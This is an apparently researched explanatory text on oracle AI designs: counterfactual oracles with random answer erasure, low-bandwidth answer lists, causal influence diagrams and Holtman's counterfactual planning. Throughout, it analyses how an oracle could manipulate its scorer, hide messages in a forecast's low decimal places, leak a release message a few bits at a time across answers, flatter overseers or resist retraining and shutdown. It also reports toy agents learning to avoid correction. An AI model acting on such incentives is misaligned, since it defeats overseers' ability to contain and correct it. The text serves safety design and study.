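The third test covers manipulation of users and of the scorer. The oracle has no reason to manipulate its users, although an answer could still mislead them by accident. It could have a reason to manipulate the scorer, because only the scorer receives the answer in an erasure event, and the oracle's reward depends on what the scorer does. A 2019 forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, first argued that a simple enough scorer leaves nothing to manipulate. The system would store the answer in protected memory and measure its distance from an independently recorded result. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical system and that making it hard to hack repeats the problem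 of boxing. The operators would still be running a system that was looking for ways to hurt them.

The post's author partly conceded the point. A predictor that minimises the true distance between its answer and the result behaves the same as one that minimises the number the scorer computes, as long as neither has a chance to tamper, so training can't favour one over the other. Even the first kind could reduce the true distance by changing the result. Designers need a predictor that acts as though it had no influence over the result, even where it has some. Similarly, *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than factual ones, but that the ideal would be a predictor that ignores its own effects, which is unlikely to arise by default and which nobody knows how to train.

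On the fourth test, the oracle has no reason to break the off switch, but it also has no reason to say so if the switch is broken. Alice can partly make up for this by asking, for example, for the probability that next week's automatic inspection will find a fault in the switch. The oracle would then have a reason to answer honestly. But Alice has to think of the question, and the inspection has to happen in erasure events as well.

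The design does not help with the fifth test. If Alice asks what code her engineers would have written by December, the best answer is a forecast of that code, including any flaws. Whether the resulting program accepts correction depends on those engineers.

### How a small leak undoes the design

So far the zero reward has been perfectly reliable. Suppose instead that the rule fails with a small probability *d*. For example, the software might leave the reward open for a while after Alice has read the answer, and a released oracle could then change it. Let *V* be the reward it would collect, and *c* the score that it would lose in an erasure event by giving the manipulative answer instead of the honest one. Manipulation pays when

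(1 − P(*E*))·*d*·*V* > P(*E*)·*c*.

Take a 1% chance of erasure, one failure in 10,000 and a lost score of 1. If release is worth 1,000, the left side is 0.099 and the right side is 0.01, so the oracle manipulates. If release is worth 1, the left side is about 0.0001 and the oracle stays honest. These numbers are invented, but the inequality shows what the design is sensitive to:

| Chance of erasure | Chance the zero-reward rule fails | Score lost by manipulating | Value of release above which manipulation pays |
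|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 101 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,111 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,101 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Erasing more answers makes the oracle safer but less useful. A hard limit on the reward also helps, because release can't be worth 1,000 perfect scores if the system can never record more than one.

The last row is a problem because, under squared error, a forecast that is off by 0.001 loses only a millionth of a point. If the oracle can hide a message in the third decimal place, manipulation barely lowers its score, so a very small leak is enough to make it worthwhile. Alice could round every answer before reading it, which limits how much the oracle can express and moves the design towards the low-bandwidth oracle. The guarantee is exact only when there is no leak, because then the left side is zero and no value of *V* is high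 enough to make manipulation worthwhile.

### What erasure costs

The oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased. If the chance of erasure is 1%, collecting 1,000 training examples takes 100,000 questions on average, and those 1,000 questions go unanswered. A question about an event a year away also can't be used for training until the year has passed.

The zeros can cause problems if the oracle learns by trial and error from its rewards. On average, they shrink the difference between good and bad answers without changing which is better. But if the oracle can't distinguish a zero for an unscored answer from a zero for a bad one, it receives mostly noise and may learn very slowly or learn the wrong thing. Skipping the update after every answer that somebody has read avoids this problem. An oracle that is still guessing at random might also write a message that persuades someone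 to release it, but for a long message the chance is tiny, and training doesn't increase it.

Scoring has to be automatic, which rules out many of the questions people most want to ask. Alice must define *F* fully enough for a machine to determine its value without her. She could ask what a share will cost on June 1, but not whether a plan is good for the company. Armstrong considers letting Alice enter the value herself in erasure events, but warns that this would take great discipline because she would have to judge the outcome dispassionately without knowing the oracle's prediction.

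### Ordinary training on past questions

Developers who train a forecaster on questions that were resolved before the model answered them already get much of the effect of erasure. A model that learns in 2026 from elections held in 2024 can't change who won. Its output doesn't affect the expected value of *F*, which is the condition the derivation depends on, so this training never rewards influence over the event. The 2019 forum post lists this condition as an essential part of the counterfactual oracle. The oracle's output must not influence the label, which is the recorded result the scorer compares it with. People producing the label may look at the question but not at the oracle's answer.

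Unlike questions whose answers are randomly erased, past questions may differ from the ones people ask later, so a model may behave well on the old ones and badly on the new ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a remedy called "counterfactual oversight". In Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, people label a random subset of the cases that the system handles in use, chosen after the system has decided what to do. If the system can't predict the choice, any case might be a training case, so the system can't behave well only in training. A developer can combine the two methods by training on past questions first and then using occasional erasures to keep the model up to date.

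Developers lose this protection if they retrain the model online on the outcomes of forecasts that people have read. As in the previous section, repeated refitting then moves the petrol forecaster from the erased-world answer of 20% towards the self-consistent answer of 1/3, so the model no longer describes a world without its forecasts. If the developers also keep whichever version scores best on live questions, they favour the false answer of 0.

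To keep the protection, they would have to retrain only on questions whose forecasts they had withheld from everyone. Even this isn't enough if other people publish forecasts from similar systems, because those forecasts influence the recorded outcomes.

Offline training and erasure both keep a reward for influence out of the training data, but neither guarantees what the trained model will aim at. A learning procedure can easily reward the wrong thing, as an example from the discussion of the 2019 post shows. The procedure judges the model on one episode at a time, replacing all its parameters with random ones if it fails and leaving it unchanged if it succeeds. Although each judgement depends only on the current episode, the models that last are those whose behaviour also leads to success in future episodes. Over a long run, the procedure therefore selects for the kind of planning that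 a counterfactual oracle must not do. Ordinary gradient training has no such obvious mechanism.

### A sequence predictor with an erasure marker

Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward function, and Armstrong answered in his 2019 post on sequence predictors that it doesn't. His alternative oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Sometimes the operators erase the prediction and add a special marker to the oracle's record. The oracle's task is always to predict the next observation as if that marker had just appeared, whether or not it has.

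The erasure works only if the probability of each possible next observation, given the record and the marker, is the same for every prediction the oracle might have made. This condition fails if information leaks out despite the erasure. Without an explicit marker, an oracle with a causal model of the world can assume that the erasure happens and predict what would follow.

This version's answers are easy to interpret because they describe what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction. A prediction of what will happen once people have read it refers to itself, and it may be hard to guess which answers are self-consistent. Operators can also ask for both predictions and compare them. In the petrol market, the oracle would give 20% with the marker and might give 1/3 without it, and the gap of 13 percentage points indicates how much the forecast can influence the event. A large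 gap is a reason for caution about publishing, though it doesn't show whether the influence would be good or bad.

Armstrong extends the same idea to AIs that act. As in the previous section, *b* is whatever the system should not gain by influencing, here the state of a corrigibility button. Let *â* be a default action, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ<sub>β</sub> P(*b* = β given *â*) × E[score given *b* = β and *a*].

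The first factor uses the default action, so the system evaluates each plan as though the button had the same chance of being pressed whatever the system did. An action therefore gets no credit for blocking the button. The formula works only if every state of *b* that is possible under the default action is also possible under the other actions. If some action made a press impossible, the formula could not evaluate what happens when the system takes that action and somebody presses the button. The system also ignores its harmful influence on *b*, so it has no reason to protect the button.

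### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design lets Alice read every answer. She writes a list of permitted answers in advance, and the oracle can only pick one. An unrestricted string of ten letters and digits can carry about 60 bits of information, but most such strings are meaningless as answers. A choice from a list of 1,000 companies carries about 10 bits. If the shortest message that could get the oracle released needs much more than 10 bits, the oracle can't send it.

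Alice defines the question through the reward. If she wants the company whose shares will do best this year, she can reward the oracle based on the company's rank *r* among *n* companies, with (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), or with 1/*r* if she cares mostly about first place. Suppose that, of five companies, one is certain to finish second and another is equally likely to finish first or last. The first formula gives the safe company 0.75 and the risky one 0.5 on average. Under 1/*r* they get 0.5 and 0.6, so the oracle picks the risky one instead.

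The reward can also come from human judgement, which the counterfactual oracle can hardly use. If the oracle can predict how Alice will judge, she doesn't have to explain her criterion, so she can ask for things that people recognise only when they see them. But Alice enters the reward after she has read the answer and experienced its consequences, so the oracle gains by picking whatever will impress her at the end of the episode.

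The low-bandwidth oracle is a factual oracle, and its answer can still influence what happens. Armstrong therefore recommends questions that are "top-answer-preserving". Suppose one answer has the highest expected reward if the oracle says nothing. The question is top-answer-preserving if that answer also has the highest expected reward when each possible answer is judged in the world where the oracle has given it. On such questions, the oracle describes the best option more than it creates it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely option is enough to make it likely.

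A second set-up with the 26 companies shows how a question can fail this condition. The oracle picks the most profitable company from a random list of 14. Being picked adds 10 to the profit of A, C, E and every second company after that, and takes 10 from the profit of any other company. Suppose the list had only B, with an average profit of 22, and K, with 13. If the oracle picks B, B falls to 12 and K is slightly ahead. If it picks K, K rises to 23 and beats B. The oracle therefore does best by picking K, even though B would be clearly ahead if the oracle were silent.

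Armstrong limits the reward to one episode here too, because otherwise the oracle could send a dangerous message over many answers, a few bits at a time. The best questions are therefore ones that Alice can break into small steps, so that she can check and reward each answer before asking for the next. If she needs answers from two oracles before she can reward either, each can supply part of the message.

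Alice also has no reliable way to decide how long the list may be. Armstrong notes that the shortest dangerous message might be very short if the box is badly built, or very long if the oracle must convince a large group of sceptics who each have a veto. If Alice is cautious, she will tend to choose a list too short to be of much use.

On the five tests, the low-bandwidth oracle is mostly contained but only partly corrigible. Erasure removes the oracle's reason to manipulate, whereas a short list of answers removes most of the means but leaves the reason. Suppose the operators ask which of three maintenance plans will work best, and one of them involves turning the oracle off before the end of the episode, so that it never receives its reward. The oracle has a reason to recommend one of the other two even if the shutdown plan is best, and the list allows it to do so. The oracle also can't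 report a broken off switch unless somebody has put that answer on the list.

### Looking for useful questions

Given these restrictions, it isn't obvious that either oracle could do much valuable work. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong announced *Contest*, a competition with $1,000 in prizes for questions that were both safe and useful. He offered $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

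His example was a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder could ask a low-bandwidth oracle to name one team, fund that team and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice did better over the year. With a counterfactual oracle, the funder commits that whenever an answer is erased, it will pick two teams at random and compare them a year later. The oracle then forecasts which team would most consistently beat the others. Both methods get advice on a question with no agreed measure of success by predicting how people will later judge the teams. In the second method, those people would have to judge without having seen the oracle's answer.

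The strongest entries for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work, and Wei Dai won the counterfactual oracle prize with such suggestions. In one entry, the oracle would predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over some future period if nobody saw its answer. A machine-learning model would score the prediction by its similarity to the posts that readers rated highest. Researchers would get to read roughly what they would have written anyway, but earlier. The oracle would have a reason to exploit any weakness in the similarity model, so the entry included a simpler measure as a fallback.

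Another entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict a message that the operators commit to write one week later, which would be the most useful one they could send to their past selves. The message could contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. It could also come from a hostile AI that had taken control during that week. A later section covers this danger.

A more ambitious entry built answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. When the oracle's answer is erased, a person works out their own answer with the oracle's help on sub-questions, and an automatic system compares the two answers. Other participants asked whether the oracle might shape its sub-answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. It has a reason to do so only if it optimizes for more than its score on the current question, in which case it could benefit because the person reads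 the sub-answers before writing the answer used for scoring.

Several of these proposals ask the oracle to predict people. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that an oracle unable to predict humans exactly might approximate them with something human-like that has non-human values. The oracle's answers could then be unsafe even though nothing had rewarded it for unsafe answers.

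## Finding the remaining incentives with causal influence diagrams

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing a petrol shortage, but it may still gain by influencing its scorer or its own replacement. Such incentives are easy to overlook in a system with many parts. Designers can search for them with a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and scores whose arrows show what causes what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives proven tests that rule out some incentives from the arrows alone.

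### What the arrows claim

A diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the choices the system makes, chance nodes are things that happen in the world, and utility nodes are the scores whose sum the system maximises. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly influence the second. An arrow into a decision means that the system has access to that node's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

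Leaving an arrow out of the diagram is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because a drawn arrow only allows for some influence. If a designer draws no path from the oracle's answer to the shortage, the diagram implies that no answer, however it is worded, would change the chance of a shortage.

The diagram contains no numbers, which suits oracle designers because they rarely know how strongly readers will react to an answer. They do know many of the arrows, because they decide who sees the answer and what the scorer receives.

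### Testing for control and response

Suppose the oracle gives its best answer, and let *U* be its score. Now imagine that one variable *X* turns out as it would have after some other answer *d*, while everything else still follows from the answer the oracle actually gave. Call the resulting score *U*(*X*<sub>d</sub>). The oracle has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy, this swap changes the expected score:

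E[*U*(*X*<sub>d</sub>)] ≠ E[*U*].

In the original petrol market, the factual oracle does best by announcing 0%, which leaves a 20% chance of a shortage and an expected loss of 0.2. If the oracle were still scored on an answer of 0% but drivers reacted as though it had announced 100%, the chance of a shortage would be 60% and the expected loss 0.6. The oracle's score therefore depends on how its answer affects the chance of a shortage.

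The graphical test is simpler than the definition. An instrumental control incentive on *X* is possible exactly when the arrows lead from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Such a path means that some choice of numbers would create the incentive, but the real numbers may not. For example, if the chance of a shortage were 0.3 + 0.4*p*, the oracle's best answer would be 50%, which loses 0.25 whether or not there is a shortage. The oracle would then have no incentive to control the shortage, even though the path would still be there.

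The system has a response incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy, some change to *X* would change its decision. To test for one, a designer deletes the arrow into the decision from each observation that adds no useful information to the others. A response incentive on *X* is possible if a path still leads from *X* to the decision. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Gender doesn't affect grades, so the designer deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. Race affects which high school people attend, so the best predictions may respond to race even though the predictor never observes it.

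Designers of a corrigible system want it to have a response incentive on the shutdown instruction but no control incentive. These are separate properties by definition, and a system can easily have one without the other.

### Two drawings of the counterfactual oracle

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew an ordinary question-answering system with four nodes: the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. The system sees the question before it answers. People read the answer, so an arrow runs from the answer to the world state. The reward depends on whether the answer was correct, so it has arrows from the other three nodes. The path that matters is

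answer → world state → reward.

In the paper's older terminology, there is an "intervention incentive" on a variable if the system would score higher if it could set that variable, whether or not it can. *Agent Incentives* calls this positive value of control, and uses "instrumental control incentive" only for variables that the decision can influence.

For the counterfactual oracle, the 2019 paper draws two diagrams, and a biased coin flip determines which one applies. In *read mode*, people read the answer and the reward is always 0, so the diagram has no arrows into the reward. In *reward mode*, which is the erasure event, nobody reads the answer, so the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world state. Both modes therefore break the path from the answer through the world state to the reward. In reward mode, the oracle would still benefit if the world became easier to predict, but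 its answer can't cause that.

A single diagram with the coin as an extra node would fail the test. It would need an arrow from the answer to the world for one mode and an arrow from the world to the reward for the other, and together these form a path. There is still no incentive under the definition, because swapping in the world state from another answer wouldn't change the reward in read mode, where it is fixed, or in reward mode, where every answer leaves the world the same. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that causal diagrams handle changing causal relationships poorly. The safety claim therefore depends on the calculation behind the erasure design, including its assumption that the answer can't influence the coin.

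Neither mode removes the path from answer to reward that runs through the scorer. If a designer draws the scorer's memory as a node, it lies on that path, and cutting the path would also remove the reward for accuracy. The test can't distinguish an answer that scores well because it is accurate from one that scores well because it corrupts the memory, so the designers have to rule out corruption by other means.

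*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) represents the same oracle with a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world that share the same background conditions. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual one. The arrow from the answer to the actual world state stays, but the designers replace the arrow from that state to the reward with one from the counterfactual world state. The answer doesn't influence the counterfactual world, so no path runs from the answer through either world state to the reward.

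Once people have read an answer, no scorer can observe what would have happened if they had not. The twin network therefore only describes what the oracle should maximise. The coin makes it possible to reward the oracle for this, because nobody reads the answer in an erasure event, so the scorer can observe what happens without it.

### Influence that remains as a side effect

The twin network keeps the arrow from the answer to the actual world, so the oracle's answer still affects the world, but the oracle gains nothing from that effect. In the petrol market, the honest counterfactual answer of 20% raises the chance of a shortage to 28% once people read it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduced the *impact incentive* to cover such cases. An impact incentive exists when every optimal policy changes a variable from what it would have been under some baseline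 policy, whether or not the system benefits from the change. It is possible whenever the decision can influence both the variable and a utility node, even along separate paths.

A designer could try to reduce the side effect by penalising the oracle for changing the chance of a shortage. Carey points out that such a penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects, because the system gains by keeping that variable near its baseline. In the petrol market, announcing 0 leaves the chance of a shortage where it would be without a forecast, so a large enough penalty makes the oracle announce 0, even though that forecast is false.

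### Adding a node for retraining or shutdown

The published diagrams of the counterfactual oracle have no node for the oracle's retraining or shutdown. This section adds two nodes, one for what readers do after seeing the answer and one for whether the operators retrain the oracle or shut it down. This extension is not a published result. One arrow runs from the answer to the readers' node, and another runs from there to the retraining node. The key question is whether any arrow leads from the retraining node to a reward.

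When the system is scored on a single answer, an arrow runs from the retraining node to the reward only if the question is about retraining or a shutdown would stop the scorer before it assigns the reward. When the score is summed over many answers, there is always an arrow from the retraining node to the later rewards.

| Oracle and score | Path through the retraining node | Control incentive possible? |
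|---|---|---|
| Factual, one answer, unrelated question | None | No |
| Factual, one answer, question about retraining | Answer → readers → retraining → reward | Yes |
| Counterfactual, one answer, question about retraining | Broken in both modes | No |
| Factual, summed score | Answer → readers → retraining → later rewards | Yes |
| Counterfactual, summed score | Answer → readers → retraining → later rewards, in read mode | Yes |

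The last row shows why hiding answers gives so little protection against an oracle that plans across episodes. Read mode removes the arrows into the current episode's reward but not those into later rewards, which the answer can still affect because people read it.

The 2021 tests cover only one decision, but the system's later answers are decisions too. Carey's rule for this case is to treat every other decision as a chance node and apply the ordinary test. If the test finds no path, there is no incentive, however the system makes its other decisions.

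*MONA* (2025) proves a similar result for AI systems that act step by step. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", is a training method in which an overseer's approval forms part of each step's reward. The paper uses the 2021 path test to show that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current step's state, reward and approval. For oracles, this supports scoring each answer separately. But the agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so a myopic oracle that people grade by approval could gain by flattering them.

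The extension can also test for a response incentive. Suppose the oracle sees an instruction to stop before it answers. If the instruction provides no information about the event in question, its arrow into the answer is useless and the designer deletes it. No response incentive remains, and an oracle that ignores the instruction scores as well as one that obeys it. If the question is about the company that runs the oracle, the instruction may be informative, and the oracle then has a reason to adjust its forecast, but not to obey. Operators therefore need a switch that works whether or not the oracle obeys.

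### Learning a goal without steering the lesson

Retraining may also change what a system is trying to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their reward function from people while acting on it. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. A career in banking gives a reward of 10 and one in medicine gives 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. The researchers call this kind of learning process riggable.

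A reward-learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can shift the average of the reward functions it might learn. The agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to earn the reward if its own side loses instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose victory is rewarded, so the average stays the same, but the agent will switch because losing on purpose is easier. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but can't change.

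Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the correct reward function counterfactually, as the one the agent would have learned by following a chosen default policy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If its goal is instead the reward somebody would have written had the agent never been turned on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. In a diagram, the counterfactual removes the arrow from the agent's behaviour to the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues regard the counterfactual oracle as a version of this construction.

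They also trained simple agents on a grid of 12 squares, treating the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the standard agent learned to ask neither. Its goal therefore remained an even mixture of the two careers, and it went straight for the banker's money, earning 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct one. The counterfactual agent went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer, and earned an average of 2.45 by the correct measure, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. These are toy agents, but the first result shows one learning to avoid a correction it could predict.

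Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. They may even have to define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is awkward for corrigibility because the agent has no incentive to influence the planned learning process, but it also has no incentive to support changing it. If the designers later decide that the mother was the wrong person to ask, the agent's goal will still be whatever she would have said.

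### Following a shutdown instruction

Carey also asks what would make a shutdown instruction protect the person who gives it. The thesis, which incorporates the earlier paper by Carey and Everitt, models an AI that acts, may receive a request to shut down, and then acts again. Three conditions together guarantee that the human does not end up worse off on average than a neutral level of utility:

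- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever stopping looks better, and the system behaves in a way that keeps the human vigilant.
- Caution: if the system shuts down, the human's expected utility is at least neutral.

Caution rules out the oracle that has become too important to the economy for anyone to turn off.

Removing the control incentive on the instruction does not guarantee all three conditions. Under utility indifference, which makes the system's utility the same with or without shutdown, the system need not preserve equipment that it uses only for shutting down, and it may build other systems that ignore the instruction. Carey finds that a variant called causal indifference does better. The system prepares both for receiving the instruction and for not receiving it, but plans as though it couldn't change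 the probability of either, so it has a reason to remain able to obey. Neither method gives the system a reason to keep the human properly informed, which is a serious gap for an oracle.

Even together, the three conditions permit some manipulation. In Carey's example, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Letting it continue is still a net benefit, so a vigilant human need not stop it. An oracle with very valuable forecasts could slant its answers on other subjects and still meet the conditions, though it would fail the test against manipulating its users. Carey also describes an algorithm that imposes the conditions directly, but it requires the human's utility function, and a designer who knew that function would have much less need for shutdown instructions.

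### What a diagram can miss

The path test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A reward rule that fails once in 10,000 episodes puts the same arrow back in the graph as one that always fails. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it.

Every result also depends on the arrows being right. If readers leak an erased answer, or a rival publishes a similar forecast because it saw this one, a diagram without those arrows will make an unsafe design look safe. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for adding value nodes to a causal graph. It creates a value node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows from that variable and from its direct effects, but none for variables that matter only through what they cause. This makes the arrows into the score less arbitrary, but somebody must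 still supply the causal graph.

The test can give different results for the same system depending on which node the diagram treats as the utility. Carey considers a system that estimates the total reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, the future state lies on a path to it, and the test finds a control incentive. If the utility node is the estimate, the future state is only a side effect, and the test finds no control incentive, although the system would behave identically. An oracle that picks each answer by its estimated effect on all future scores could be misclassified as a one-answer oracle in the same way.

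The utility node is also partly fictional. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* notes that a model with frozen parameters receives no reward once it is in use. The diagram therefore predicts the model's behaviour only if the model acts as though it were still maximising its training reward. Whether it does is an empirical question that a later section discusses.

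## An oracle that plans in a world where its screen is blank

Designers can program an oracle to maximise the score in its diagram, instead of relying on training to produce that behaviour. Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, treats causal diagrams this way, as specifications for engineers to build from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines planners that choose whichever action does best in a deliberately incorrect model of the world. One of these planners is an oracle, and in its model, people who look at its screen always find it blank.

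### Two worlds and the rule that joins them

Holtman describes each system with two diagrams. One shows the *learning world*, the environment the system acts in, which is normally the real world. At each time step, the environment is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *S*(*s*′, *s*, *a*). The function *S* covers everything about how the environment works, and nobody knows it exactly. At each step, the system adds an entry with the old state, the action and the new state to its observational record. The record can start empty or include logs from earlier runs and simulators.

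A learning algorithm turns the record into a function *L* that approximates *S*. A petrol oracle's record would include weeks when the screen showed 20% and weeks when it showed 30%, along with what drivers did next. From these, *L* would estimate the chance of a shortage after each announcement.

The *planning world* exists only inside the computer. It starts from the current state, uses *L* to predict what follows each action, and adds a reward function. The program searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected reward in this world. An *agent definition* then joins the two worlds by making the best action in the planning world the one the system takes in the learning world. At the next step, the system builds a new planning world from the longer record.

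A system is a factual planner if its planning world is as accurate as *L* allows. The lying oracle of the earlier sections is a factual planner that forecasts petrol shortages for a squared-error score. Its model includes drivers who react to the screen, so it scores best by announcing 0. A counterfactual planner can have the same record and the same *L*, but its designers alter the planning world.

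The paper's first example is a planner whose planning world ends after *N* steps, although the system keeps running. It never starts a project whose benefits would all come after step *N*, because its planning world has no later steps. In *Graphical World Models, Counterfactuals, and Machine Learning Agents*, a forum version of part of the paper, Holtman calls the safety benefits "somewhat underwhelming". A reader asked what a step would be for a system that plans in chunks such as "go to the store". Holtman replied that the learner would also have to estimate how long each chunk takes, which he thinks is fairly easy because the records can include time stamps.

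### Why no wording raises the score

The oracle's only possible actions are texts on a screen. To keep things simple, Holtman assumes that every question is about the world two time steps later. In the planning world, the program tries out a text *a*<sub>0</sub>, but the people there see the blank screen *a*<sub>blank</sub>, so the two predicted transitions are

*L*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*, *a*<sub>blank</sub>) and *L*(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>blank</sub>).

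The reward is *qual*(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *p*), which measures how well the text predicts *p*, the property that the question asks about. The program reads *p* from *s*<sub>2</sub>.

The text enters this calculation only as the first argument of *qual*. Suppose the program considers the text "A shortage is certain, so fill up today". In a factual planning world, *L* would receive that text and predict queues at the pumps. Here *L* receives a blank screen, so the chance of a shortage stays at 20% whatever the text is. Under squared error, a forecast of 20% has the lowest expected loss, as it did with random erasure. A threat or a plea to keep the machine running would also leave *p* unchanged, and it would score badly as a prediction.

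A more powerful search doesn't change this result, but honesty still depends on the function *qual*, which the paper leaves open. The best text is the honest probability if *qual* is a proper scoring rule. But if *qual* only loosely measures how well a text fits the facts, the program might find a vague answer that fits every outcome, which would be useless but not manipulative.

The design also avoids two weaknesses of random erasure. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, a physical scorer receives the hidden answer, and an oracle could gain by corrupting the scorer. In this design, *qual* is a calculation on modelled states, and the text never reaches any modelled hardware.

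The other weakness was that erasure hardly protects against an oracle that adds up its scores over many questions. If the oracle plans in a world where its screen is always blank, nothing it writes affects whether more questions come in that world. Holtman's definition scores only one answer, but the same reasoning extends to a sum over 100. The oracle might expect 80 more points if it stays on, but no wording would make staying on more likely, and a false answer would still lose points for accuracy. It therefore has no reason to use its answers to prevent shutdown or retraining. It also has no reason to report a broken off switch. This is theoretical, since the paper defines the oracle mathematically and reports no experiment with it.

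### Predicting a reaction to silence

If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased at random, users lose about one answer in a hundred. Holtman's oracle hides its answers only inside the model it plans with, so users get all of them. This makes the learner's task harder, because planning always requires a prediction of what follows a blank screen, and if the real screen always shows an answer, the data contains no such case. Data on how drivers react to forecasts of 20%, 28% and 50% doesn't show how they would react to no forecast. In the petrol market, a blank screen happens to have the same effect as announcing 0. But drivers who are used to a forecast every Monday might take a blank screen as a sign that officials are hiding something.

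Holtman recognises the problem and gives two remedies. One is to blank the real screen at random, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. In his framework this is a kind of exploration, where the system sometimes acts at random so that the record shows what happens. Users again lose some answers, though perhaps fewer, because *L* learns about petrol markets from every episode and needs the erasures only to learn what effect a blank screen has. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network learned only from erased episodes.

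The erasures have to be random. If the only blank screens in the record came from power cuts, *L* might learn that petrol stations close after the screen goes blank. Random erasure separates the effect of the blank screen from the effects of anything else that was going wrong that day.

The other remedy uses answers to different questions, without withholding any. In a week when the screen showed a wheat forecast, drivers learned nothing about petrol, so that week is evidence of what happens without a petrol forecast.

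It fails when people are waiting for the answer. Suppose everyone knows that a central bank has asked the oracle whether a particular bank will suffer a run. To use invented numbers, the chance of a run is 10% if nobody has asked, but 40% if the central bank has asked and the screen stays blank, because depositors assume the worst. An estimate based on the wheat weeks would be 10%, because nobody was waiting for news about the bank in those weeks. The correct prediction for the planning world is 40%, which is what the design is meant to compute, although 10% may be more useful for most purposes.

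Random erasures that include questions of this kind can teach *L* how depositors react to a blank screen, but they may also change that reaction. If depositors know that a lottery hides one answer in a hundred, a blank screen is much less alarming, and the 40% might fall back towards 10%. This works only if the lottery is real and public, which gives up part of the design's advantage. The paper doesn't discuss questions where a blank screen is itself informative.

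Questions about whether the oracle will be corrected are probably among the worst affected. Suppose the operators ask whether they will retrain it by March. In the planning world, the screen has stayed blank since they asked, so they will very likely decide that the system is broken and retrain it. An honest oracle might answer 95%. That is the probability that they would retrain an oracle that appears broken, so it is little help to operators deciding what to do with a working one.

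Designers could try editing the planning world's starting state so that nobody has asked the oracle a question. Holtman describes similar edits for other purposes, such as adding an imaginary barrier around the computer, but these edits require a model whose contents engineers can read and change.

### Grading the learner without the reward

Holtman was somewhat surprised by how tractable problems like the stop button became in this framework. He explains that researchers usually judge an agent, including its learning system, by how close it comes to the maximum possible reward. By that standard, a system that plans in a false world is defective, and a more intelligent one ought to correct the mistake. He instead judges the learner only by whether *L* ≈ *S*, for instance by requiring a minimum score on a benchmark that compares the two. A better learner produces a better *L*, but the planning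 code still blanks the screen. A more intelligent system therefore predicts more accurately what would happen with a blank screen, but it still plans as if no one will read its output.

Rationality alone doesn't imply that a system will undo its own safety measures. Holtman argues that anyone who expects a rational agent to eventually work around such a restriction is confusing the agent in the planning world with the one in the learning world. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function. Anyone who wants to assign a reward to the real system can give it one point whenever it does what its definition prescribes, and its behaviour is then perfectly rational. This is a good reply to the general argument, but it applies only if engineers have actually built a system with this structure.

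Developers could also undo the separation by accident. A team that compares the oracle's petrol forecasts with outcomes will see a persistent error, because drivers read the forecasts. If the team keeps whichever version has the best live score, it will favour an *L* that wrongly predicts no shortages after a blank screen, because that version displays 0, the false answer that scores best. This selection would favour manipulation even if the planning code were exactly as specified. The team has to grade *L* instead on how well it predicts what happened next, given the actual state and the text displayed.

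Blanking the real screen is the only direct way to test the oracle's predictions about a world where its screen is blank. Holtman acknowledges that nobody can test every combination of state and action in a complex environment. The predictions this oracle depends on most may therefore be the least tested.

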